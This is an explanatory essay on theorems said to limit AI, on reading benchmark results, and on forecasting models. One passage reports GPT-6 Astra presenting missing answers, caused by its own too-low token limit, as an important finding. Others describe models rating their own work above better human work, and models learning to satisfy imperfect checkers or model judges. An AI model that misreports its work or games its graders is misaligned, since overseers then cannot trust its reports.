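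In a 2026 article on the risks of combining psychology with AI, van Rooij and Guest treat the theorem as established. They write that their earlier paper showed human-level AI to be intractable, and that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. They don't discuss the objection about distributions or mention that the result depends on an unproved assumption about NP. Their claim about the sun also requires an estimate of running time, which can't be derived from the theorem.

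Elsewhere, the article makes the more modest claim that there is no good reason to expect machine learning to produce a tractable account of general human abilities. This is a judgement about the evidence, and someone could hold it without the theorem.

The article also extends the argument to science. Radboud University, where both authors work, reports their warning that it is a fallacy to think cognitive science can be automated. They base this partly on the Ingenia theorem and partly on a 2021 analysis by Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij, who modelled the task of inferring a system's cognitive processes from its behaviour. That argument needs its own bridge premise, that the problems scientists face are among the hard cases. It also applies to human scientists, as the authors accept in the 2026 article, and human scientists still make progress.

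### Which parts are proved

| Claim | Kind of support | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable | Proof, with a condition | The unproved belief that no fast method, even one using randomness, solves every problem in NP |
| A fast method that learned from every efficiently sampled distribution would solve Perfect-vs-Chance | Proof | Nothing further |
| AI-by-Learning, as formally defined, is intractable | Formal argument | The two claims above |
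| Human behaviour is one of the hard cases | Bridge premise | Evidence that nobody has provided, and children's learning counts against it |
| Human-level AI won't arrive in the next few decades | Heuristic | The bridge premise, the size of the real problem, and the assumption that human-level AI must imitate humans |

The belief about NP is a minor weakness, since most specialists share it. The bridge premise is a serious one.

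Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger argument when they object to the word "inevitable". They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed must have a method that provably finds the answer in a realistic time, and that no AI company has one. But this standard applies only to people who claim certainty. A forecaster who gives human-level AI an 80% chance by some date is making an inductive claim, which needs a good track record rather than a theorem.

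## Theorems about what language models cannot compute

The Ingenia theorem concerned the difficulty of finding a program for human-level AI. Other theorems concern what a trained language model can compute. In January 2026, Landymore reported one of these in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, describing it as a claimed proof that agents have a hard ceiling at a "pretty low" level of complexity.

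The proof appears in *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025). Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, wrote it with his son Varin. They consider a prompt of N tokens that contains a computational task "of complexity O(n³) or higher", where n is smaller than N. They conclude that a language model, or an agent based on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". A hallucination is usually a fluent statement that is false or made up, though they use the word more broadly. Their argument has three steps:

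1. A language model performs about N²·d operations on a prompt of N tokens, where d is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. The N² comes from attention, a mechanism that compares every token with every other.
2. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems that a computer can solve within a longer time limit have no solution within a shorter one.
3. A model therefore can't correctly carry out a task that needs more than about N²·d operations.

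Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem in 1965 by constructing a problem that no program can solve within a given number of steps. The input is a program's code, and the task is to run that program on its own code for at most that many steps and give the opposite answer. Any program that always finishes within the limit gives the wrong answer when the input is its own code. A computer with somewhat more time can solve the problem.

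### Checking the proof

The N²·d in step 1 is the amount of computation in one pass over the prompt, but a model makes another pass for every token it generates. If it generates T tokens, the total is about (N + T)²·d. With a prompt of 100 tokens and an output of 10,000 tokens, that is about 10,000 times the figure in the proof. Sikka and Sikka describe this token-by-token process themselves but leave it out of their theorem.

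The formula also describes only how the work grows, so it can't be used to calculate the total number of operations. They measured a small Llama model and found that it performs about 109 billion operations on any prompt of 17 tokens. N²·d would equal that only if d were about 378 million, but in this model d is 3,072. Their formula omits the work of using each of the model's 3.2 billion parameters for every token, which is most of the work on a short prompt.

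Step 2 shows that some hard problem exists, but not that matrix multiplication, booking a flight or any other particular task is hard. Showing that takes a separate proof for each task, and computer scientists have very few such proofs.

The phrase "O(n³) or higher" can't fill this gap, because O(n³) is an upper limit. It means the time grows no faster than n³, which is also true of adding up n numbers. One of the paper's examples, multiplying two n-by-n matrices, takes about n³ steps by the method taught in schools, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method whose running time grows more slowly than n³.

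The theorem also compares n³ with N² as if n and N were about the same size. Writing two n-by-n matrices in a prompt takes at least one token per entry, so N is at least 2n² and N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. For two 100-by-100 matrices, N² is at least 400 million, while the schoolbook method takes about a million multiplications. The model therefore has enough operations, though it might still get the answer wrong for other reasons.

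Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* quotes a version of the theorem that replaces n³ with N³ and requires d to be smaller than N. This removes the mismatch, since N³ is then larger than N²·d. However, this version no longer covers the matrix example, where the work grows no faster than N^1.5, and it does not fix the other errors.

Two more of the paper's examples have problems of their own:

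- **Listing strings:** A short prompt can ask for every string of k tokens from a given set. With only two tokens to choose from and k = 300, no computer could ever finish writing the list. But Sikka and Sikka say that a model also can't work out how many such strings there are, and that is just 2 multiplied by itself k times.
- **Checking a route:** The task is to confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest possible. Comparing it with every alternative would mean checking about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. But an exact method from 1962 takes roughly 20² × 2²⁰ steps, or about 420 million, which is far fewer than the 109 billion operations they measured for a 17-token prompt.

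Finally, they count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it without properly carrying out the task. No test score could then refute the theorem, and a customer who only needs the right answer would have little reason to worry about it.

### What the Sikkas concede

In their discussion, Sikka and Sikka limit the claim to individual models. They write that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", and mention composite systems that combine a model with more rigorous methods. An agent that can run code is a composite system, so these concessions exempt most current agents from the theorem, even though it explicitly mentions agents.

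They don't believe that reasoning models escape the limit, though they call this an intuition and promise a more rigorous analysis. One reason they give is that each step of a reasoning model still has the same limited complexity, and a single step may need more. But many limited steps can add up to a large computation, as they do in a computer's processor. The concession about several models working together also counts against this argument, because a model that rereads its own output does the same calculation as a row of identical models passing text along.

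Their other reason is that models can't write nearly enough reasoning tokens for many complex tasks, and they cite Apple's puzzle experiments in support. This point is sensible, but it concerns token budgets, which developers can change, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

### How much a chain of thought adds

Computer scientists have worked out much more precisely how the number of tokens affects what a transformer can compute. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results.

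If a transformer has to answer immediately and its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of reasonable size, which can include majority votes among its parts, can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups n times. Following the ball seems to require a chain of steps that grows with n. Most theorists believe that this problem lies outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, a transformer with any fixed number of layers will fail once there are enough swaps, whatever its parameters.

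With a chain of thought, the model can write down where the ball is after each swap. More generally, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t intermediate tokens, as long as t grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, and can run any algorithm.

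In this construction, each token records one step of the Turing machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol the machine is now reading, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to get the machine's position on the tape, then retrieves the symbol from the most recent token that records a write at that position.

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
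|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Anything a Turing machine can solve in about n steps, including the cup game |
| About n² | Also whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal also proved a limit in the other direction. A Turing machine can reproduce what a transformer does with an input of n tokens and t intermediate tokens in about n² + t² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. If a task needs n³ steps on a Turing machine, the transformer must therefore write at least about n^1.5 intermediate tokens, and about n³ are enough. For an input of 100 tokens, the number needed is between 1,000 and 1,000,000, ignoring constants. This is a sound version of what Sikka and Sikka were trying to show, but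 it implies only that a hard task takes many tokens, not that the model must fail.

The result is also idealised. It assumes small changes to the standard design and a simplified kind of attention that gives equal weight to the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a 2026 paper removed the assumption about attention by proving that transformers with ordinary attention can also simulate any Turing machine, given unlimited intermediate tokens. But the theorems still let the input grow without limit, while real models have a fixed context window.

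The most important gap is between what a transformer could do with suitable parameters and what it learns to do in training. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their positive results don't show that a transformer can learn to use its intermediate tokens well. Their upper limits are easier to apply to trained models, because a model can't learn to do something that no setting of its parameters allows.

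Experiments give the theory some support. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested four arithmetic problems and found that transformers needed a chain of thought for the three that are inherently serial. But trained models may not use their tokens the way the construction does. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a study, co-authored by Merrill, in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. Dots can't record the state of a Turing machine, so the extra tokens must have helped in some other way.

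### Why hallucination is "inevitable"

Web Directions recommends asking four questions about any theorem that seems to show what AI can't do:

- What exactly did the theorem model?
- What did the proof assume?
- Do the systems that people actually run satisfy those assumptions?
- Do the theorem's own authors disclaim the strong reading?

The article assumes that the proof itself is nearly always correct and accepts the Sikkas' proof. That proof contains errors, which is a good reason to check the derivation as well.

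In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treated a language model as any computable function that turns one string into another, and the truth as a computable function, f, that gives the one correct answer to every string. A model hallucinates in their sense if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one string wrong. They asked whether some training procedure could produce a model that makes no mistakes, whatever f is.

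Their proof uses the same trick as the time hierarchy theorem. List all the models in one column and all the questions along the top, then choose the truth so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on. Here is an invented example:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
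| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list now gets at least one answer wrong. Xu and colleagues also define the correct answer to the nth question so that it differs from the answers of the first n models, which makes every model wrong infinitely often.

The proof is correct, but its "truth" is a function constructed to contradict the models, and that function need not be anything people want to know. If the function is addition, a short program gets every answer right. The theorem therefore shows that no model is right in every possible world, and applying it to the real world requires a further premise connecting the two. Van Rooij and colleagues' proof has a similar gap.

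Xu and colleagues partly fill the gap by naming some real problems that no program can solve in every case, such as deciding whether one statement in first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics, follows from another. A model that always answers yes or no to such questions will sometimes be wrong. But they also note that a model can say "I don't know", and that a model that never answers does not hallucinate.

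They limit their practical conclusion to models "trained only with input-output pairs" that people use as general problem solvers, and say that the theorem doesn't apply to models with outside knowledge or tools. This exemption is too broad. A calculator is a computable function, so a model with a calculator is still computable, and the same argument can construct an f that the combination gets wrong. The exemption does hold for a source that supplies information about f itself, such as a database that somebody keeps correct.

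Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, present the same argument as a limit that scaling can't overcome. That is true, but the theorem applies equally to a model with ten parameters and one with a trillion, so it can't be used to predict how much better the larger one will be. Their proof that every model fails infinitely often contains a mistake. To choose which model to contradict on question k, they take the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. This remainder is always k, so their construction contradicts each model only once. The conclusion is still correct, because Xu and colleagues' construction proves it.

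### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still almost never be wrong in use. Suppose someone picks a positive whole number at random, with probability 1/2 of picking 1, 1/4 of picking 2, 1/8 of picking 3, and so on. Infinitely many numbers are above 20, but the chance of picking one of them is about one in a million.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) turned this observation into a theorem in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They proved that some training method, given enough good data, makes the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small. The result holds for any distribution of questions and any truth, including those that Xu and colleagues constructed.

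The training method in the proof memorises the answer to each question it has seen, up to a certain length, and returns an empty string for everything else. It needs enough data to cover almost every short question people are likely to ask. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of data can be enormous and don't propose that anyone build such a system. They assume that every answer in the training data is acceptable and that the training questions come from the same distribution as the questions people later ask.

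*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) rejects this last assumption. The world keeps changing, so people will ask about things the training data didn't cover, and no finite set of past data can ensure correct answers about the future. This is a fair objection to reading the theorem as a guarantee about real models. But it doesn't support the stronger reading of the original result, because it gives a different reason for errors and no error rate.

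Suzuki and colleagues show that a low error rate is compatible with the inevitability theorem. They conclude that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the theorem. They are right about the theorem, but blaming the data explains little when the data required could never exist. Their result also doesn't establish how often a real model hallucinates, which has to be measured.

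### Training a model on its own output

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, addresses the proponents' idea that AI could keep improving by learning from data it has generated. In Zenil's setup, each generation of models learns from a mixture of fresh real data, whose share is α, and the previous generation's output. Zenil argues that as α approaches zero, the models lose diversity and drift away from the truth.

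The loss of diversity comes from sampling. Suppose a model produces a rare word once in every 1,000 words on average, and its successor learns from a sample of 1,000 words. The chance that the word doesn't appear in the sample is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear and the successor copies the sample exactly, the word will be missing from the training data of every later generation.

To explain the drift, Zenil follows the average μ of some feature of the output:

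μₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)·μₜ + α·μ_P + noise

Here μ_P is the true average, and the noise is the random error from one round of training. If α is zero, nothing pulls the average back towards the truth, and after 100 rounds the variance of the accumulated error is 100 times that of a single round. If α stays at 10%, the variance levels off at about 5.3 times that of a single round, so a small, steady supply of real data prevents most of the drift.

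The claim that a vanishing share of fresh data makes collapse inevitable is too strong, because the calculation assumes that each round adds the same amount of noise. If developers used larger samples each round, so that the variance of the added noise shrank as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the total variance would never exceed about 1.64 times that of the first round, even with no fresh data.

Zenil also cites the data processing inequality, which implies that a model can't gain information about the world by processing its own output. This is correct, but a system can still become much more capable by working out the consequences of the information it already has. The rules of chess, for example, contain everything needed to work out the best move, yet a player who knows only the rules plays badly.

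To improve itself, a system needs some way to tell good results from bad ones. Zenil accepts that the impossibility results don't cover systems whose truth is encoded in a formal environment a computer can run, such as a game or a proof checker, but argues that no perfect checker exists for open-ended language or the physical world. Web Directions quotes a version of the paper with a clearer disclaimer, that the results "do not prove that all forms of recursive self-improvement collapse".

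An imperfect checker can still help. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 95% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. About 93% of the accepted answers are then correct, so they are much better training data than the model's unfiltered output. Over many rounds of training, though, the model may learn to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts. Zenil is right to raise this danger, but gives only an informal argument, not a proof that it must lead to collapse.

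Developers train their best models with human data, tests, proof checkers and other outside signals, not in the closed loop Zenil describes. Zenil's distinction fits Epoch AI's finding that progress has sped up mainly where a computer can check the answer. The theorem is therefore a reason to ask forecasters where they expect the outside signal to come from in other fields. It isn't evidence that progress will stop, or that it will stop by a particular date.

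### How an engineer can use these theorems

The results on chain of thought are the most useful for design. If a task involves a long series of dependent steps, an engineer should let the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Adding parameters without adding layers doesn't remove the limit on how many dependent steps a model can carry out before answering, but letting it write more tokens can. Merrill and Sabharwal published their theorem almost a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. A sceptic who predicted that models would fail at long serial tasks was partly right about models that answer at once, but the theorem doesn't support the same prediction about models that reason at length.

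Rough step counts can also show when to use another tool. At one token per step, the exact method for 20 cities would take 420 million tokens, far more than fit in a context window of a million tokens. An ordinary program can do the same calculation in seconds, so the model should write and run that program.

Sikka and Sikka are right that checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, for example when confirming that a route is the shortest. But some answers come with evidence that is easy to check, such as a formal proof or a list of values that meets every condition in a SAT problem. An engineer can ask the model for that evidence and have an ordinary program check it.

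When no program can correctly answer every question of some kind, a system built to answer such questions needs a way to decline. Tools that analyse software already work like this, because no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Engineers can then measure how often the system declines to answer real questions and how often its answers are wrong.

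## What success or failure on a test shows

A measured error rate applies to one system, tested on one set of questions under particular conditions. People often use such results to argue that language models can or can't do a kind of task at all. One genuine success shows that a system can do a task, but a failure shows only that it didn't do it under those conditions. A different prompt, more time or a tool might have changed the result.

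### How much a run of failures rules out

Failure becomes more informative with repetition. If a system succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the success rate, with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 tries without a success, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3%. This uses the approximation 3/n, where n is the number of tries, which is poor when n is small. After a single failure, the exact limit is 95%, which rules out almost nothing.

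The limit applies only to the prompt and tools the testers used. If their prompt left out one of a puzzle's rules, that omission could cause all 100 failures, and a corrected prompt might succeed every time. A low success rate can also be good enough. At a rate of 1%, a system that makes 500 tries has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and if a program can check the answers, the failures waste only time and money.

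One success in 100 tries is compatible with a success rate as low as 0.05%, or about one in 2,000. It shows that the system can do the task, but not that it usually will, and it shows this only if the success wasn't a lucky guess or a memorized answer. Guesses on a question with four options are right a quarter of the time, and a model may have seen the answer in its training data.

### Apple's puzzles

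The failures that sceptics cite most often come from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple paper that tested models on puzzles of increasing size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving N discs takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven discs, 255 for eight and 8,191 for 13. The other puzzles involved swapping two groups of checkers, taking pairs of people across a river in a small boat, and rearranging stacks of blocks. The models had to write out every move as text, and a simulator checked each one.

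The team compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without a long chain of thought, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3. On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

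The researchers sampled 25 answers for each puzzle. No success in 25 tries puts the models' success rate below about 11% when they write out the moves without tools. That is enough to show they were unreliable at carrying out long procedures this way.

Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* drew a much broader conclusion, that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "seem truly remote". Claude solved fewer than 80% of the seven-disc puzzles and almost none with eight discs, although first-year students routinely write programs that solve such puzzles. The result fitted an argument Marcus had made since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to fail outside it.

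Marcus concedes that many people also fail with eight discs, but replies that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer. This is a reasonable standard, but a system held to it should be allowed to use a computer, and the models in Apple's experiment couldn't run code. Marcus adds that models don't write code reliably either. That may have been true in 2025, but the puzzle results aren't evidence for it.

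Two readers commented under the article that a chatbot had solved the puzzle for them, one with eight discs and one with nine. If either is right, a chatbot could already solve the puzzle at that size, though neither reader gave a success rate.

### The replies, and a rerun with tools

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted mostly by Claude Opus, objected that the experiment did not separate the ability to reason from the ability to produce a very long answer. Some of the river puzzles were also impossible, because no more than five pairs can cross with a boat for three, and models were sometimes given six.

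Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimated that the Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 discs takes roughly 65,500 tokens to write out, at about eight tokens per move. A typical output limit was 64,000 tokens, so no model under that limit could have written out the full solution, even if it could work out every move. They also pointed out that errors compound, so a model that gets 99.99% of moves right has only a 44% chance of getting all 8,191 right.

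Neither explanation accounts for the failures at eight discs. The solution has 255 moves, which take only about 2,000 tokens. If the error rate per move were constant, a model that solved 80% of seven-disc puzzles should solve about 64% with eight discs, and one that solved 60% should solve about 36%. Claude solved almost none. The replies therefore explain why the largest puzzles were unfair, but the models also had a real weakness that appeared well before the output limit.

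Khan and colleagues then reran the river puzzle on two OpenAI models. Without tools, the reasoning model o4-mini failed even with five pairs and a boat for three, and sometimes called solvable puzzles "logically impossible". When o4-mini and GPT-4o, a model without long reasoning, could run Python code, both solved every version tested with up to five pairs. Both models then attempted 20 pairs with a boat for four. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a faulty plan and didn't detect that its solution broke the rules. The first plan from o4-mini was also faulty, but its own simulation revealed the error, and it switched to a method that worked.

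The 20-pair solution shows that a reasoning model with a code interpreter could solve a puzzle of that size, but not how often, because Khan and colleagues present a case study without success rates. GPT-4o's failure shows even less, since one failed run is compatible with almost any success rate. The larger puzzle may not be harder, either, because in a boat that holds four, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, however many pairs there are.

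So Apple's experiment measured what some models of early 2025 could do without tools. It can't establish a limit on later models or on systems with tools. But its results still matter to developers who deploy models without tools on tasks that require long sequences of exact steps.

### What a computer-checked proof settles

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-found proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns networks in which every point needs a label, and each link has a rule by which the label at one end determines the label at the other. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard to tell networks where some labelling satisfies nearly all the rules from networks where no labelling satisfies more than a tiny share. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that the release included a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can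 check every step.

People cite such proofs in support of at least three claims:

- The theorem is proved.
- An AI system can find proofs of this kind.
- Scaling is the reason it can.

The Lean check settles whether the theorem is proved. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but that takes far less work than checking the whole proof.

The release also shows that AI systems can find such proofs. Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so the training data couldn't have contained a proof, and a long proof can't be a lucky guess. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. This is strong evidence against the view that such systems can only reproduce what people have already written. It doesn't refute Marcus's milder claim that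 they are unreliable on unfamiliar problems, because a proof search can fail thousands of times before it succeeds.

A proof may also come from a system much larger than one model answering one question. Live Science (2026) reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. If all of them ran throughout, that is about 100 years of work for a single agent.

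Credit for that proof's method is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished human work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the theorem is still proved, but the proof is weaker evidence that AI can find new methods without help. AI systems have found several other major proofs, so the general claim that they can do so doesn't depend on this case.

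### Was scaling the reason?

To show that scaling was the reason, a proponent needs evidence that the same methods with less compute would not have found the proof. A success can't provide this by itself, because developers usually change several things at once. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for a model that has helped solve long-open mathematical problems, credits years of research and large bets on pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of data), reinforcement learning and alignment. The newsletter Latent Space calls the model OpenAI's first "Stargate and lightly looped" model. Stargate is OpenAI's programme of very large data centres, and a looped model runs its data through some of the same layers more than once. If that description is right, compute and the model's design changed together.

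Separating the causes would take an experiment in which developers change compute and methods independently. These invented figures show how many of 100 hard problems each of four models might solve:

| | Old methods | New methods |
|---|---|---|
| Less compute | 5 | 20 |
| More compute | 15 | 60 |

More compute adds 10 solved problems with the old methods and 40 with the new ones. A proponent of scaling could truthfully say that the model would have solved only 20 problems without the extra compute, and a sceptic could reply just as truthfully that extra compute alone would have raised the total only from 5 to 15. Neither could say what share of the improvement is due to scaling, because the extra compute and the new methods make each other more effective. Only the developers could run the experiment on frontier models, and it would be expensive.

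Public scores are weaker evidence. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch AI's capability index by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. If total compute alone determined ability, the same model should lead in both subjects. The difference suggests that what developers train a model to do also matters, though it doesn't show how much.

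### Leaked questions and changed conditions

Most successes are scores on tests whose questions already exist, which makes them less clear-cut than a new proof. If 20% of a test's questions have leaked into the training data, and a model gets all of those right but only 60% of the rest, it will score 68%. Questions can leak without the developer cheating, because people discuss them online and developers train models on text from the web.

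Models can also repeat the answer they learned for a well-known question when it no longer applies. In tests by Google researchers, some models gave the textbook answer to a famous riddle even though the researchers had changed the detail that the answer depended on.

Testers can reduce the risk by keeping questions private or writing new ones, but users of a benchmark often can't tell how carefully its makers did this. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

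Test conditions affect how to interpret a success as well as a failure. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning, with software that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. According to MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, OpenAI's launch chart compared this score with those older models achieved under less favourable conditions. If people normally use Astra with that software, the 99.9% is a fair measure of what it can do, but some of its lead over the older models may come from the difference in conditions.

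### Getting it right every time

A high score can also hide how often a model fails on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The Google team gave 18 models six tries at each prompt, without tools.

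The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. If each model attempted each of the four prompts in a family four times, it would be right on all 16 tries an estimated 85.8% of the time, averaged across the five models.

| Model | One try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

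If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, it would get all 16 tries right only about 70% of the time. It does much better because it fails on nearly the same few prompts every time. Across all 18 models, consistent failures on particular prompts account for roughly half of the shortfall, and prompts that a model sometimes gets right account for the rest. Asking again helps with occasional errors but not with consistent ones. Six tries aren't always enough to tell the two apart, because a model that fails a prompt six times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 39% on that prompt.

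The team kept only prompts that at least one model had got wrong during development, so these figures don't measure how often models fail on ordinary questions. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because nobody measured how consistently people answer across all four variants. People who tried the original prompts once, without tools, answered 90.8% correctly, which is below the best models' score. If their errors were independent, they would get all 16 tries right only about 21% of the time, though people probably repeat some of their errors too. Sceptics who count inconsistency against the models should have that measurement before concluding that people are more reliable.

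When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its 16-try score rose from 55% to 97.5% on text tasks (mathematics and rule-following), but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. About 73% of all wrong answers involved errors in reading an image. These results count against a forecast that more computation at answer time will fix every weakness, but not against a forecast of progress by other means. GPT-6 Astra scored 74% on the vision tasks, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90%.

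### Tasks from a real workplace

A model can answer test questions reliably and still be bad at a job. Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Its staff grade the results against the standard they expect of each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that, of six models given 11 tasks in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

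They write that a score of 65% "is still a failed task", because someone has to find and fix every mistake. Most of the work can be unusable even when the average score is much higher, just as a 20-token answer is usually wrong when each token has a 95% chance of being right.

One of the failures repeats a mistake from the dispute over Apple's puzzles. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do.

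In Epoch AI's November round, which Hong describes, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index, so models with equal benchmark scores can perform very differently at work. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but in research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the key findings.

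This is good evidence about work at Epoch AI, but it covers only a handful of tasks at one organisation. People also grade such work less consistently than a program would. The choice of tasks keeps the average down too. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI has since partly automated that work. If testers remove each task that models master, the average can stay level while models become able to do more tasks.

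### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The contrast between the new proofs and Epoch AI's results fits this description. METR's November report complicates it, because Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

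AI can improve on open-ended tasks even as the gap between them and checkable tasks widens. Suppose success on checkable tasks rises from 50% to 95% while success on open-ended ones rises from 20% to 40%. The gap grows from 30 to 55 percentage points, even though success on open-ended tasks doubles. Once success on checkable tasks reaches 100%, the gap can only shrink, which might reflect the test's ceiling more than open-ended ability. A forecaster therefore needs to know the rate of improvement on open-ended tasks as well as the size of the gap.

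An automatic checker can greatly improve a system's results even when its underlying ability is the same. If a system searching for a proof succeeds on 1% of tries, it can make 500 attempts, use Lean to reject the failures, and almost certainly end up with a proof. If a system writes research proposals at the same success rate, someone has to read about 100 of them to find a good one. Checkers also make reinforcement learning easier. A system can therefore succeed at proofs and fail at office work, and its results on one are a poor guide to its results on the other.

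Researchers can make some open-ended work easier to score by measuring its results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The human technique has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved only 15% of its improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The result is useful because the agents fell far short even though they could measure their progress. But it concerns a single technique, and the agents might have done better with other tools or a larger budget.

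Having a model score open-ended work would be cheaper, but in Epoch AI's November tests, models ranked their own output above better work by people. Developers who rewarded models for high scores from a model judge could raise those scores without improving the work.

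## Forecast models built on judged parameters

Tests measure what AI systems can do now, so to predict when systems will reach a level none has reached, forecasters combine measured trends with estimates of things nobody has measured. The resulting model may include equations, code and thousands of simulated futures, but its answer may still depend mostly on a few numbers that someone chose.

The best-known model of this kind supports *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. When they published, the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later.

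### The inputs and the simulation

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the model published with the scenario, forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. A company with such a system could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's trend in time horizons, using the length of task that AI models complete 80% of the time.

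| Input | Value (80% interval) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes (no interval) | METR's measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
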